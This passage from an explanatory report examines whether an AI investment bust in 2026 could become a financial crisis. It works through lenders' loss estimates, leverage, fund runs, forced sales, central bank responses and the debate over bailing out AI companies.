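| $1,000 billion | 40% | 50% | $200 billion |
| $2,900 billion | 14% | 50% | $203 billion |

In the first row, the defaults could all be at neoclouds and start-ups that investors already distrust. In the last row, borrowers default on more than $400 billion, and some of them might be companies that insurers and pension funds had considered safe. Lenders' total losses would be the same in both rows, but those in the last would surprise far more people.

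### Other estimates

A stress test in Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* put losses at up to $140 billion, which is within Perkins's range. The test examined how much AI financing depends on the same cash flows, and who would bear the losses if those fell short. The investors who would lose first are mostly outside the regulated banking system. The agreement between the two estimates is mildly reassuring, but there has never been a large AI bust from which to measure default rates.

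The ECB's stress test covers falls in shares and high-yield bonds as well as credit losses. Euro-area pension funds would lose 5 to 6 percent of their assets and insurers about 4 percent, according to the Financial Times. Banks would lose at most 1.3 percent of their equity. Euro-area pension funds own roughly €3.5 trillion of assets, so they would lose around €175 billion to €210 billion. A figure of about 200 billion can therefore reflect losses at one group of investors in one region, including losses from falling prices.

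The IMF's October stability report puts the debt in 14 circular deals at $650 billion, but this is the amount lent, not the amount lost. At Perkins's default and recovery rates, lenders would lose $114 billion to $171 billion of it. Applying those rates to all of this debt is a harsh assumption, because Perkins applies them only to the weakest quarter of AI debt. The result also overlaps with Perkins's own estimate, so the two can't be added together.

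Much larger estimates usually measure something other than lenders' losses. The research firm Gartner projects a $4.9 trillion gap through 2030 between AI revenue and what data-center owners need to cover their costs and earn a decent return, according to Schmedders. Shareholders would bear most of that shortfall. If a Microsoft data center earns too little, Microsoft can still repay its bonds with profits from its other software, leaving its shareholders with less.

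### Lenders' losses and shareholders' losses

Shareholders in the Nasdaq 100 lost $2.5 trillion on November 5, more than 12 times lenders' losses in the $200 billion scenario. If prices had stayed at that day's level and households had borne the whole loss, they might have cut their spending by about $68 billion a year, or 2.7 cents for each dollar lost. A credit loss of $200 billion could do more harm than that if it fell on lenders that had borrowed heavily.

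Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs made this argument in November 2007, coincidentally also using a $200 billion loss. He expected mortgage losses of about $400 billion and assumed that banks and similar lenders would bear half. Lenders with $10 of assets for each dollar of capital might respond to a $200 billion loss by shrinking their lending by $2 trillion. If a tenth of those loans would have paid for new houses, machines or cars, spending would fall by $200 billion, about three times the effect of the shareholders' loss.

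Basis Point Insight's *Will the AI Bubble Trigger a Financial Crisis?* cites research which found that the postwar economy got through many stock bubbles without a financial crisis, but that bubbles fueled by debt can cause one.

AI losses of $200 billion might do less damage than Hatzius feared in 2007, because many of the lenders are funds with only about $2 of assets for each dollar of capital. They would have to shrink by about $400 billion to restore that ratio. The defaults would also be spread over several years, which gives lenders time to rebuild their capital from profits.

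Banks that lend to these funds also have a cushion. Private credit funds get about 30 percent of their money from banks, according to Klaas Knot, a former head of the Dutch central bank, whom Phoenix quoted in October. At that level of borrowing, a fund's loans would have to lose 70 percent of their value before its banks lost anything. Even a fund that held only the debt Perkins considers at risk would lose about 26 percent at the lower recovery rate. The cushion is smaller at funds that have borrowed far more than average.

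Comparing a whole credit bust with one bad day in the stock market is also misleading. In Perkins's scenario, lenders lose up to $190 billion while shareholders lose $20 trillion. If shareholders cut their annual spending by 2 cents for each dollar they lose, they would spend $400 billion less a year. The fall in share prices would probably hurt the economy more than the credit losses would, unless those losses hit banks with little capital.

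### Bank capital and the loss estimates of 2007

Banks hold about 43 percent of the debt that Perkins expects from companies other than the hyperscalers, so their share of a $200 billion loss would be $87 billion. That equals 3.5 percent of the roughly $2.5 trillion of equity capital at US banks, and foreign banks would bear some of it. If US banks bore the entire $200 billion, they would lose 8 percent of their capital. They have recently earned more than $250 billion a year, and in the Federal Reserve's 2025 stress test the 22 largest had enough capital to survive hypothetical losses of about $550 billion.

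These totals would be less comforting if the loans were concentrated at a few banks. If banks with a tenth of the industry's capital had made all the bad loans, the $87 billion would wipe out more than a third of their capital.

The bigger reason for caution is how badly early estimates went wrong in 2007.

| Date | Who made the estimate | What it covered | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2007 | Ben Bernanke, Federal Reserve chairman, citing others' estimates | subprime credit | $50 billion to $100 billion |
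| November 2007 | Hatzius | US mortgages | about $400 billion |
| April 2008 | IMF | US mortgages and other credit | about $945 billion |
| April 2009 | IMF | US loans and securities | about $2.7 trillion |

The estimates grew partly because they covered more kinds of debt, and the later ones included falls in the prices of securities, some of which recovered. But US banks did write off more than $450 billion of loans from 2008 through 2010, about a third of their capital at the end of 2007. Many of those loans were unrelated to subprime mortgages and went bad because people lost their jobs and businesses lost customers in the recession.

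The early subprime estimate of $100 billion was about 0.7 percent of GDP at the time, and the $200 billion AI figure is about 0.6 percent now. Like the early subprime estimates, Perkins's range covers only the debt at the center of the boom. US banks have roughly $13 trillion of loans altogether. If a recession raised the losses on them by 1 percent of that amount, it would add $130 billion.

The dot-com bust is a closer match for AI in one respect, because the borrowers were companies that had built too much equipment. In 2001 and 2002, companies around the world, many of them in telecommunications, defaulted on more than $250 billion of bonds. If creditors lost 60 cents on the dollar, their losses came to about $150 billion, or 1.4 percent of US GDP at the time. The same share of GDP in 2026 would be about $470 billion. The United States had only a mild recession, and no large US bank failed.

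## Whether an AI crash would become a financial crisis

In a financial crisis, banks or other lenders fail or stop lending, so that losses spread beyond those who took the risk. The size of lenders' losses is a poor predictor of such a crisis, as the telecommunications defaults of 2001 and 2002 showed. Much depends on how heavily the lenders have themselves borrowed and how quickly their creditors can demand repayment.

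### Crashes, recessions and financial crises

A crash is a steep fall in share prices. It does not always cause a recession, and either can happen without any lender failing. Three famous US crashes ended very differently.

| Crash | Fall in the S&P 500 | Recession | Financial crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 34% | none until 1990 | no |
| 2000–2002 | 49% | mild, eight months | no |
| 2007–2009 | 57% | severe, 18 months | yes |

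On October 19, 1987, the S&P 500 fell 20 percent in one day, more than four times its loss on November 5, 2026. Brokers and the clearing houses that settle their trades came under severe strain. The next morning the Federal Reserve promised to supply whatever cash the financial system needed. Banks kept lending to brokers, and the economy kept growing.

The dot-com bust did more damage because companies that had built too much equipment stopped investing. US unemployment rose from about 4 percent to about 6 percent. But sound businesses in other industries could still borrow, so the crash and recession did not become a financial crisis.

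After the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008, many sound businesses struggled to borrow money for wages and supplies, including manufacturers with no connection to mortgages. Such companies had been borrowing for a few weeks at a time from money market funds, which savers treat much like bank accounts. One of these funds, the Reserve Primary Fund, had about 1.2 percent of its assets in Lehman's debt. Its investors asked for about $40 billion back within two days, and investors pulled some $300 billion out of similar funds that week, which left the funds with less to lend.

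A recession without a financial crisis can still do lasting harm. Furman said on November 12 that stock busts alone rarely cause recessions, according to Raw Story, but that it "terrifies" him that companies might use a recession to replace workers with AI and never rehire them.

### Who warned of a new crisis, and why

The most detailed warning came from the ECB on November 18. Six of its economists listed ways in which AI borrowing resembles borrowing before 2008, as Lichtenberg recounts. These include off-balance-sheet commitments, circular financing, credit ratings that investors may not trust, loans that will outlast the equipment they paid for, and growing leverage outside the banks.

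The most specific comparison is with Citigroup, which had set up investment vehicles that did not appear on its balance sheet. In December 2007 it took $49 billion of their assets back onto its own balance sheet to prevent downgrades and sales at very low prices. The ECB fears that hyperscalers' commitments will return to their balance sheets in a similar way if AI earnings disappoint.

The timing is very different, though. Citigroup's vehicles had bought long-term assets largely with debt that came due within weeks or months, so they were in trouble as soon as investors stopped buying new debt. The bonds that paid for Meta's Hyperion campus run until 2049. Lichtenberg therefore describes the ECB's bad case as a slow version of what happened to Citigroup, and a company with several years to adjust has options that Citigroup lacked.

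In *ECB says financial system recalls subprime bubble that sparked 2008 crisis* (World Socialist Web Site, 2026), Nick Beams reads the ECB's review as a warning of a second subprime crisis. That reading is selective, because the ECB compared the rapid shift to debt with both the dot-com and subprime bubbles, and only the subprime bubble ended in a financial crisis.

Other warnings stressed that many things could go wrong together. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, describes AI financing as increasingly complex, circular and opaque, which makes trouble in one market more likely to reach another. It also points to high energy prices, rising interest rates and heavily indebted governments. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, has warned as chair of the Financial Stability Board that one shock could trigger several weaknesses at once. Bernstein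 was worried about opaque borrowing as well as circular financing.

In June, Zhang Tao of the BIS said that a correction could be much faster than past banking crises because AI funding increasingly passes through hedge funds, private credit and other lenders that regulators watch less closely than banks (Wu, 2026, *How AI boom exposes investors to risk*). In September, David Roche argued in Engelsberg Ideas' *The AI trade is too big not to fail* (2026) that AI would eventually spread through the economy, but perhaps only after a financial crisis. According to Roche, AI companies' stakes in one another let them borrow more but also pass on losses, so the risk looks spread out when it is concentrated.

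These warnings differ in emphasis, but for AI losses to cause a crisis like that of 2008, four things would have to be true:

- The losses fall on lenders and investors with high leverage.
- Those lenders and investors depend on short-term funding.
- They have to sell assets, and the sales spread the losses to others.
- Governments and central banks cannot contain the damage.

### How much the lenders have borrowed

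Leverage determines how large a loss an investor can survive. If a firm's assets are worth L times its own capital, a fall of 1/L in their value wipes out that capital. After a smaller loss, the firm may try to restore its old leverage by selling assets and repaying debt, which requires selling L − 1 dollars of assets for each dollar lost.

| Assets divided by capital | Fall that wipes out the capital | Sales needed per dollar lost |
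|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.3% | $29 |
| 10 | 10% | $9 |
| 3 | 33% | $2 |
| 2 | 50% | $1 |

Suppose two firms each own $100 million of loans, and the loans lose 2 percent of their value. The firm with leverage of 30 started with $3.3 million of capital and has $1.3 million left. To get back to its old leverage it has to sell $58 million of loans, more than half of what it owns. The firm with leverage of 2 started with $50 million of capital, has $48 million left, and needs to sell only $2 million of loans.

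Furman bases much of his case against a repeat of 2008 on the difference in leverage. The firms that held the riskiest mortgage assets then had leverage of 30 to 40 or more. The business development companies (BDCs) that make many of private credit's loans have about one dollar of debt per dollar of equity, or leverage of about 2. US law lets them borrow up to two dollars per dollar of equity. Even at that limit, their loans would have to lose a third of their value before the BDCs' own lenders lost anything.

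Low leverage makes a BDC unlikely to fail, but it could still stop lending. By law, a BDC can take on more debt only if its assets are worth at least 1.5 times its debt. If a BDC with $100 million of loans and $50 million of debt lost a quarter of its assets, it would be at that limit and could not borrow to make new loans. A mid-sized manufacturer that relied on it would then need another lender. This would meet the definition of a financial crisis only if it happened to many funds at once and banks did not take over the lending.

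Investors can also add leverage at several levels. If someone buys shares in the same BDC and borrows half the price, a 25 percent loss on the BDC's loans wipes out her investment. The BDC's equity falls from $50 million to $25 million, so her shares lose half their value, and she owes the rest to her lender. Her leverage is 4, but outsiders who look only at the BDC's accounts would see leverage of 2. Nobody has published a good estimate of how common such arrangements are.

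Banks have higher leverage than these funds, at roughly 10 across the US industry. But Furman considers them much safer than in 2007, and 樊 notes that the Federal Reserve's report puts their regulatory capital close to a record high. The large stand-alone investment banks, which had some of the highest leverage in 2007, no longer exist in that form. Lehman went bankrupt, commercial banks bought two others that were in severe trouble, and the remaining two became bank holding companies under Federal Reserve supervision.

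Households are in better shape too. A family that put 5 percent down on a house in 2006 had leverage of 20, and average US house prices then fell by more than a quarter. US household debt has since dropped from about 98 percent of GDP at its 2008 peak to 66 percent, by Furman's figures, and debt payments from 16 to 11 percent of income. Late payments have been rising, but from an unusually low level to about normal. A worker who loses 20 percent of her 401(k) usually hasn't borrowed to buy the shares, so she can still pay her mortgage and her bank loses nothing.

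Furman acknowledges that some things, including business debt and share valuations, are worse than in 2007. Hedge funds, which are lightly regulated funds for institutions and wealthy investors, are another exception. Many borrow heavily, and the sector's leverage is at its highest since the Federal Reserve's data begin in 2013. A few funds account for much of it. Hedge funds borrow for many kinds of trades, including trades in government bonds, so their leverage is not mainly a bet on AI. Still, the claim that losses would fall on highly leveraged investors is true of some hedge funds, though it is mostly false of private credit.

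### Whether the lenders' own creditors can run

A lender can fail even if its assets have barely lost value, because its creditors may want repayment sooner than it can collect from its borrowers. Suppose an investment bank owns $100 of mortgage bonds and has borrowed $96.70 against them overnight, with a loan it normally renews every day. One morning its creditors become nervous and will lend only $90 against the same bonds, although no homeowner has missed a payment. The bank now has to find $6.70 at once, about twice its capital of $3.30.

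Silicon Valley Bank failed in a similar way in March 2023, although share prices had not crashed. It had put much of its money into US government-backed bonds, which were among the safest in the world but lost value when interest rates rose. At the end of 2022 the unrecorded loss on its main bond portfolio was about $15 billion, nearly as much as its capital of $16 billion. The bank could have waited for the bonds to repay in full, but depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day.

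Most AI lenders are less exposed to this danger. The ECB found that private credit has little debt compared with subprime lending, and that most of its funding is long-term and not prone to panics, according to the Catalan newspaper Ara. Furman similarly finds that BDCs' debts run for about as long as their loans. US private credit is about as large in dollars as the subprime market was in 2006, around $1.5 trillion, but only about half as large relative to GDP.

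Some private credit funds let investors withdraw money every quarter, usually up to a limit of about 5 percent of the fund. The Federal Reserve (2026) reported in May that worries about loan quality had led many investors to ask for their money that spring, and that some funds had enforced the limit. The limits were still in use in November. If investors in a $10 billion fund ask for $2 billion and the limit is $500 million, each investor gets a quarter of the amount requested and has to wait for the rest.

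Such limits stop a run on one fund, but they also give investors a reason to ask for their money early, and to ask for more than they need. An investor who expects everyone else to request withdrawals in March will request hers in December. The fund will then probably shrink for years, which is bad for borrowers but much less dangerous than a collapse in a week.

Other sources of short-term money also look safer than before. Money market funds have grown, but mainly those that own government debt, and investors have rarely fled those funds in a panic. According to 樊, banks rely less than they did in 2022 on the deposits that customers are most likely to withdraw.

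AI lending has a different timing problem from the one before 2008, and it appears on the ECB's list. Lenders then used short-term debt to hold long-term assets, whereas some AI borrowers have used long-term debt to buy chips that may be obsolete within four to six years. If a cloud company borrows for ten years to buy chips that are worth little after five, its creditors have almost no collateral for the last five years. This raises the chance of default, but it does not create the conditions for a run, because the creditors cannot demand early repayment.

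### Are nervous lenders safer?

Furman's most distinctive argument, made in his November 28 article *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders*, is that lenders are most dangerous when they have built their business around something they think is completely safe. In 2006 plenty of people worried about house prices, but few worried about the securities that banks had built out of mortgages, which had the highest rating, AAA, and served as collateral for overnight loans. Without those securities, Furman argues, the fall in house prices would have caused a nasty drop in homebuilding but no financial crisis.

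He compares AI data centers to the houses, not to the securities. Companies have paid for them with their own cash, shareholders' money and long-term debt, and lenders charge the weakest companies high interest rates. A fund that expects some of its borrowers to default can set money aside and lend less to each. It is also unlikely to borrow 30 times its capital to buy such loans, because no bank would lend it the money.

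Furman's argument is a good one for lenders who have not yet committed their money, but it is weaker for those who have. Nervous lenders ask for more collateral before they lend, but once they have lent, they try to withdraw their money, which is how a run starts. Nervousness therefore makes the system safer mainly because most AI lenders cannot withdraw quickly. Furman's argument depends on the long-term funding as much as on the high interest rates.

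Investors also seem to have worried mainly about particular companies. Insurance against defaults at CoreWeave and Oracle was expensive, but the extra yield on US corporate bonds overall was still below its long-term median when the Federal Reserve finished its report in late October. It had changed little for investment-grade companies and risen only slightly for weaker ones. Lenders to companies outside AI were charging little for the risk that an AI bust would hurt those companies too.

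The closest counterpart to the AAA securities would be the highly rated bonds of hyperscalers and of ventures such as Hyperion. But a bond that depends on Meta's ability to pay is easier to understand than a security built from thousands of mortgages the buyer never examined, and investors demanded a premium on the Hyperion bonds from the start.

Furman says he is nervous too, and that if the AI boom contains a big hidden problem, he would expect to find it in the financial system. He thinks the risk is relatively small but growing, because the companies are borrowing more and planning ever larger projects.

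### What the New York Fed's survey measured

The best-known evidence of nervousness is a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, whose staff asked 23 market contacts in September and October which risks to US financial stability concerned them. Twenty named AI, making it the most common concern. That is 87 percent, up from 50 percent in the spring, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *聯儲局調查* (2026), and from 30 percent in the autumn of 2025, according to WICPA's *Fed survey* (2025).

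The 87 percent figure is the share of contacts who named AI as a risk, not the share who expected it to cause a financial crisis. Contacts could name several risks and did not have to say how likely each one was. Some who named AI meant complex financing or disappointing profits, while others meant cyberattacks that use AI, which could hurt banks even if AI shares rose. Contacts thought cyberattacks and unsustainable government debt would have the worst consequences.

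The sample is also small and not random. The Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* explains that staff choose whom to ask, and that the contacts include people at broker-dealers, banks and investment funds. The spring survey had 20 contacts, so the jump from 50 to 87 percent amounts to about ten more people. They answered before the midterm elections and the worst of the sell-off, so they were not reacting to November's losses.

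A risk that many professionals worry about may be less dangerous than one they have missed. In the Federal Reserve's November 2019 report, contacts talked about trade disputes, and four months later a pandemic froze financial markets. If Furman is right about nervous lenders, the survey is mildly good news. But it records what people say about risk, and their firms may keep buying AI debt because competitors do.

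### How forced sales could spread the losses

Forced sales spread losses because they lower prices for everyone who owns the same asset. The simplest case is an investor who borrows from a broker to buy shares. US rules generally let her borrow up to half the price, and the broker must ask for more cash if her own stake falls below 25 percent of the shares' value. If she bought $100 of Nvidia shares with $50 of borrowed money, she would reach that limit when the shares had fallen by a third, to about $67. If she cannot pay, the broker sells her shares, which pushes the price down and triggers the same demand for other investors who borrowed.

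If an investor had bought $100 of Nvidia shares on October 6 with $50 of her own money and the maximum loan of $50, the shares' 47.5 percent fall by November 20 would have left her with $2.50, assuming her broker had not already sold them. Brokers therefore probably forced some of November's selling. In this example, though, the broker still gets its money back, so the investor bears the whole loss.

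Hedge funds could carry losses from AI shares into unrelated markets. Suppose a fund has $10 billion of capital and $120 billion of assets, of which $20 billion are AI shares and $100 billion are Treasuries. If the AI shares fall 20 percent, the fund loses $4 billion. Its capital drops to $6 billion, and its ratio of assets to capital rises from 12 to about 19. To get back to 12, it has to sell $44 billion of assets. Its AI shares are now worth only $16 billion, so most of what it sells has to be Treasuries, even though the loss came from the AI shares.

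Something like this happened in March 2020, when hedge funds and many other investors sold Treasuries to raise cash. Prices fell just when investors would normally buy Treasuries for safety, and the Federal Reserve had to buy about $1 trillion of them within weeks. A repeat would also hurt banks, which still have large unrecorded losses on fixed-rate assets, as 樊 points out. On November 5, 2026, by contrast, investors bought Treasuries and their prices rose, which would have helped both the banks and the hedge fund in the example.

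The Bank of England has the best evidence so far of how much such selling spread in 2026. Hedge funds that were reducing their leverage apparently helped drive up French government bond yields. But the effect on other countries' bonds, including British ones, was limited, and Britain's government bond market worked normally. The Bank concludes that existing weaknesses made some price moves larger, but that spillovers between markets remained small. This counts against the crisis scenario, although an 18 percent fall in the Nasdaq Composite is a much milder test than the 40 to 50 percent falls in some forecasts.

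Losses can also spread through links that nobody had noticed. In August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas froze three funds worth less than €2 billion because it could no longer value their US mortgage securities. Banks did not know which of their competitors had similar problems, so they became reluctant to lend to one another even overnight. The ECB lent them €95 billion that same day, an amount that reflected this uncertainty rather than the three funds' losses.

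AI lending has some of the same opacity. The Federal Reserve's report describes complicated links between the companies that build data centers, the bond market, private lenders and special-purpose entities, and says they need close monitoring. The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026) says that debt finance raises the risk that a change of mood will spread losses from the stock market to other markets. The figures that lenders publish cannot rule out a hidden concentration of losses, but that is true in any year, so opacity alone is weak evidence that a crisis is coming.

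Zhang's warning that a correction would be unusually fast applies well to hedge funds, because their lenders can ask for more collateral every day. But losses in private credit would probably emerge over many months, because the loans rarely trade and funds limit withdrawals. Speed also matters less than leverage, since the 1987 crash was extremely fast but did not cause a wider financial crisis.

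Bailey's concern about several weaknesses at once is harder to answer. Suppose that a wave of AI defaults, a sell-off in government bonds and a run on some banks each have a 10 percent chance in a given year. The chance of all three in the same year is 0.1 percent if they are unrelated, but it could be almost 10 percent if one cause can set off all of them. Rising interest rates were an obvious candidate for such a cause in late 2026, because they make AI borrowers more likely to default, reduce the value of banks' bonds and raise governments' borrowing costs. An AI crash that began with a jump in interest rates would therefore be much more dangerous than one that began with disappointing sales.

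### Cutting interest rates while inflation is high

After the dot-com crash, the Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate from 6.5 percent to 1.75 percent within a year. In 2007 and 2008, it cut the rate from 5.25 percent to almost zero. In late November 2026, the rate was between 3.75 and 4 percent, according to Duprey (2026) in *The Fed Just Said AI May Be a Major Threat*. The Fed could therefore cut it by almost 4 percentage points, somewhat less than it did in either earlier case.

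The Federal Reserve, however, was raising interest rates. Inflation was between 3.5 and 4 percent, well above its 2 percent target, and investors widely expected another quarter-point increase on December 9. Other large central banks were also raising rates. Cutting rates sharply in response to falling share prices might add to inflation, but weak borrowers could default if officials waited for inflation to fall.

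This conflict would probably ease in a severe crash. John Williams, president of the New York Fed, attributed the inflation to demand from AI investment, tariffs, and armed conflicts that had raised energy prices. He thought the tariffs' effect had largely faded. A collapse in AI spending would remove much of the extra demand for chips, but it would do little about a war that disrupts energy supplies.

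The Federal Reserve has also cut rates when inflation was too high. By the end of April 2008 it had lowered its rate to 2 percent, although consumer prices had risen about 4 percent over the previous year. A year later prices were falling. Inflation is therefore more likely to delay cuts in a mild slump than to prevent them in a financial crisis.

Lower rates would not save every AI company. If CoreWeave has to pay 15 percent interest and the Federal Reserve cuts its rate by 2 percentage points, the company might still pay 13 percent, or more if investors have become more worried about it.

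### Emergency lending

Central banks can also lend to institutions that have run short of cash, even when inflation is high. In September 2022, with British inflation at about 10 percent, pension funds had to sell government bonds to meet demands for collateral, and the sales pushed prices down further. The Bank of England ended this cycle by buying £19 billion of bonds over 13 trading days, and it went on raising interest rates. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve set up an emergency program for banks and raised rates ten days later.

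These cases are strong evidence that the authorities would not be powerless. They are less reassuring about AI's main lenders, because emergency tools work best for banks. A US bank with good collateral can borrow from the Federal Reserve on any business day, while a private credit fund normally cannot. The ECB reported in November that protections against system-wide risks are less developed for financial firms other than banks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI valuations and debt risks threaten financial stability* (2026).

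US law also limits what the Federal Reserve can do for other companies. In 2008 it rescued the insurer AIG with a loan made for that company alone. Congress later banned such loans. An emergency program now has to be open to many borrowers, needs the Treasury secretary's approval and cannot lend to insolvent companies. The Federal Reserve could still support the corporate bond market as a whole, as it did in 2020. That would help Oracle if investors were refusing to buy even sound companies' bonds, but it would not help an AI developer that had lost its customers.

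If lenders lost too much capital, only the government could replace it, and Congress would have to approve the rescue. In September 2008 the House of Representatives rejected a $700 billion rescue for banks. The S&P 500 fell almost 9 percent that day, and the House passed an amended version four days later.

Krugman predicted on November 12 that a bust within two years would bring no spending package, because the White House and Congress could not agree on one. Furman was less sure, noting that President Trump had acted aggressively during the pandemic and might like to sign stimulus checks. Bernstein pointed out that the deficit already exceeded 6 percent of GDP. That is more than $2 trillion a year, and a package worth 3 percent of GDP would add another $1 trillion.

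The US government could probably still borrow that much, but it has less room than it used to. Its debt to investors has risen from about 35 percent of GDP in 2007 to about 100 percent now. The Bank of England warns that rising public debt is making governments around the world less able to respond to shocks. If investors demanded higher yields to finance a rescue, the bonds that banks already own would lose value.

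### The dispute over rescuing AI companies

In November 2025, a public dispute arose over whether the government should rescue AI companies themselves. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal guarantee could make it cheaper to borrow for chips. After strong criticism, Friar said that OpenAI was not seeking one, and chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, ruled out a federal bailout for AI, arguing that if one of the large US developers failed, others would take its place.

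Sacks's argument is strong if only one developer is in trouble. Bankruptcy does not destroy a data center or a trained model. WorldCom's network kept carrying calls and internet traffic while the company was in bankruptcy, and customers of a failed AI developer could switch to a competitor. The argument is weaker if many developers fail together, because the survivors might also be short of money and unwilling to take over their rivals' leases.

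The US government has rescued industrial companies before. It committed about $80 billion to the car industry from late 2008, mostly to General Motors and Chrysler, and got most of it back. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel, which was struggling but not bankrupt. An administration that sees AI as a contest with China might support an AI developer for similar reasons, whatever its officials said beforehand.

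Stopping a financial crisis would not require rescuing OpenAI. If the company failed, the government could let its shareholders lose everything and its landlords look for new tenants, and still lend to sound banks that had run short of cash. A rescue would also protect lenders who had knowingly taken a risk for a high return.

The expectation of a rescue could do harm even before a crash. Suppose lenders expect to lose 6 percent a year on loans to a risky AI company and charge an extra 6 percent interest to cover it. If they believe the government would bear half the losses, they can charge an extra 3 percent instead, and more data centers of doubtful value will get built. Lenders would also have less reason to be nervous, and their nervousness is what Furman finds most reassuring about the boom.
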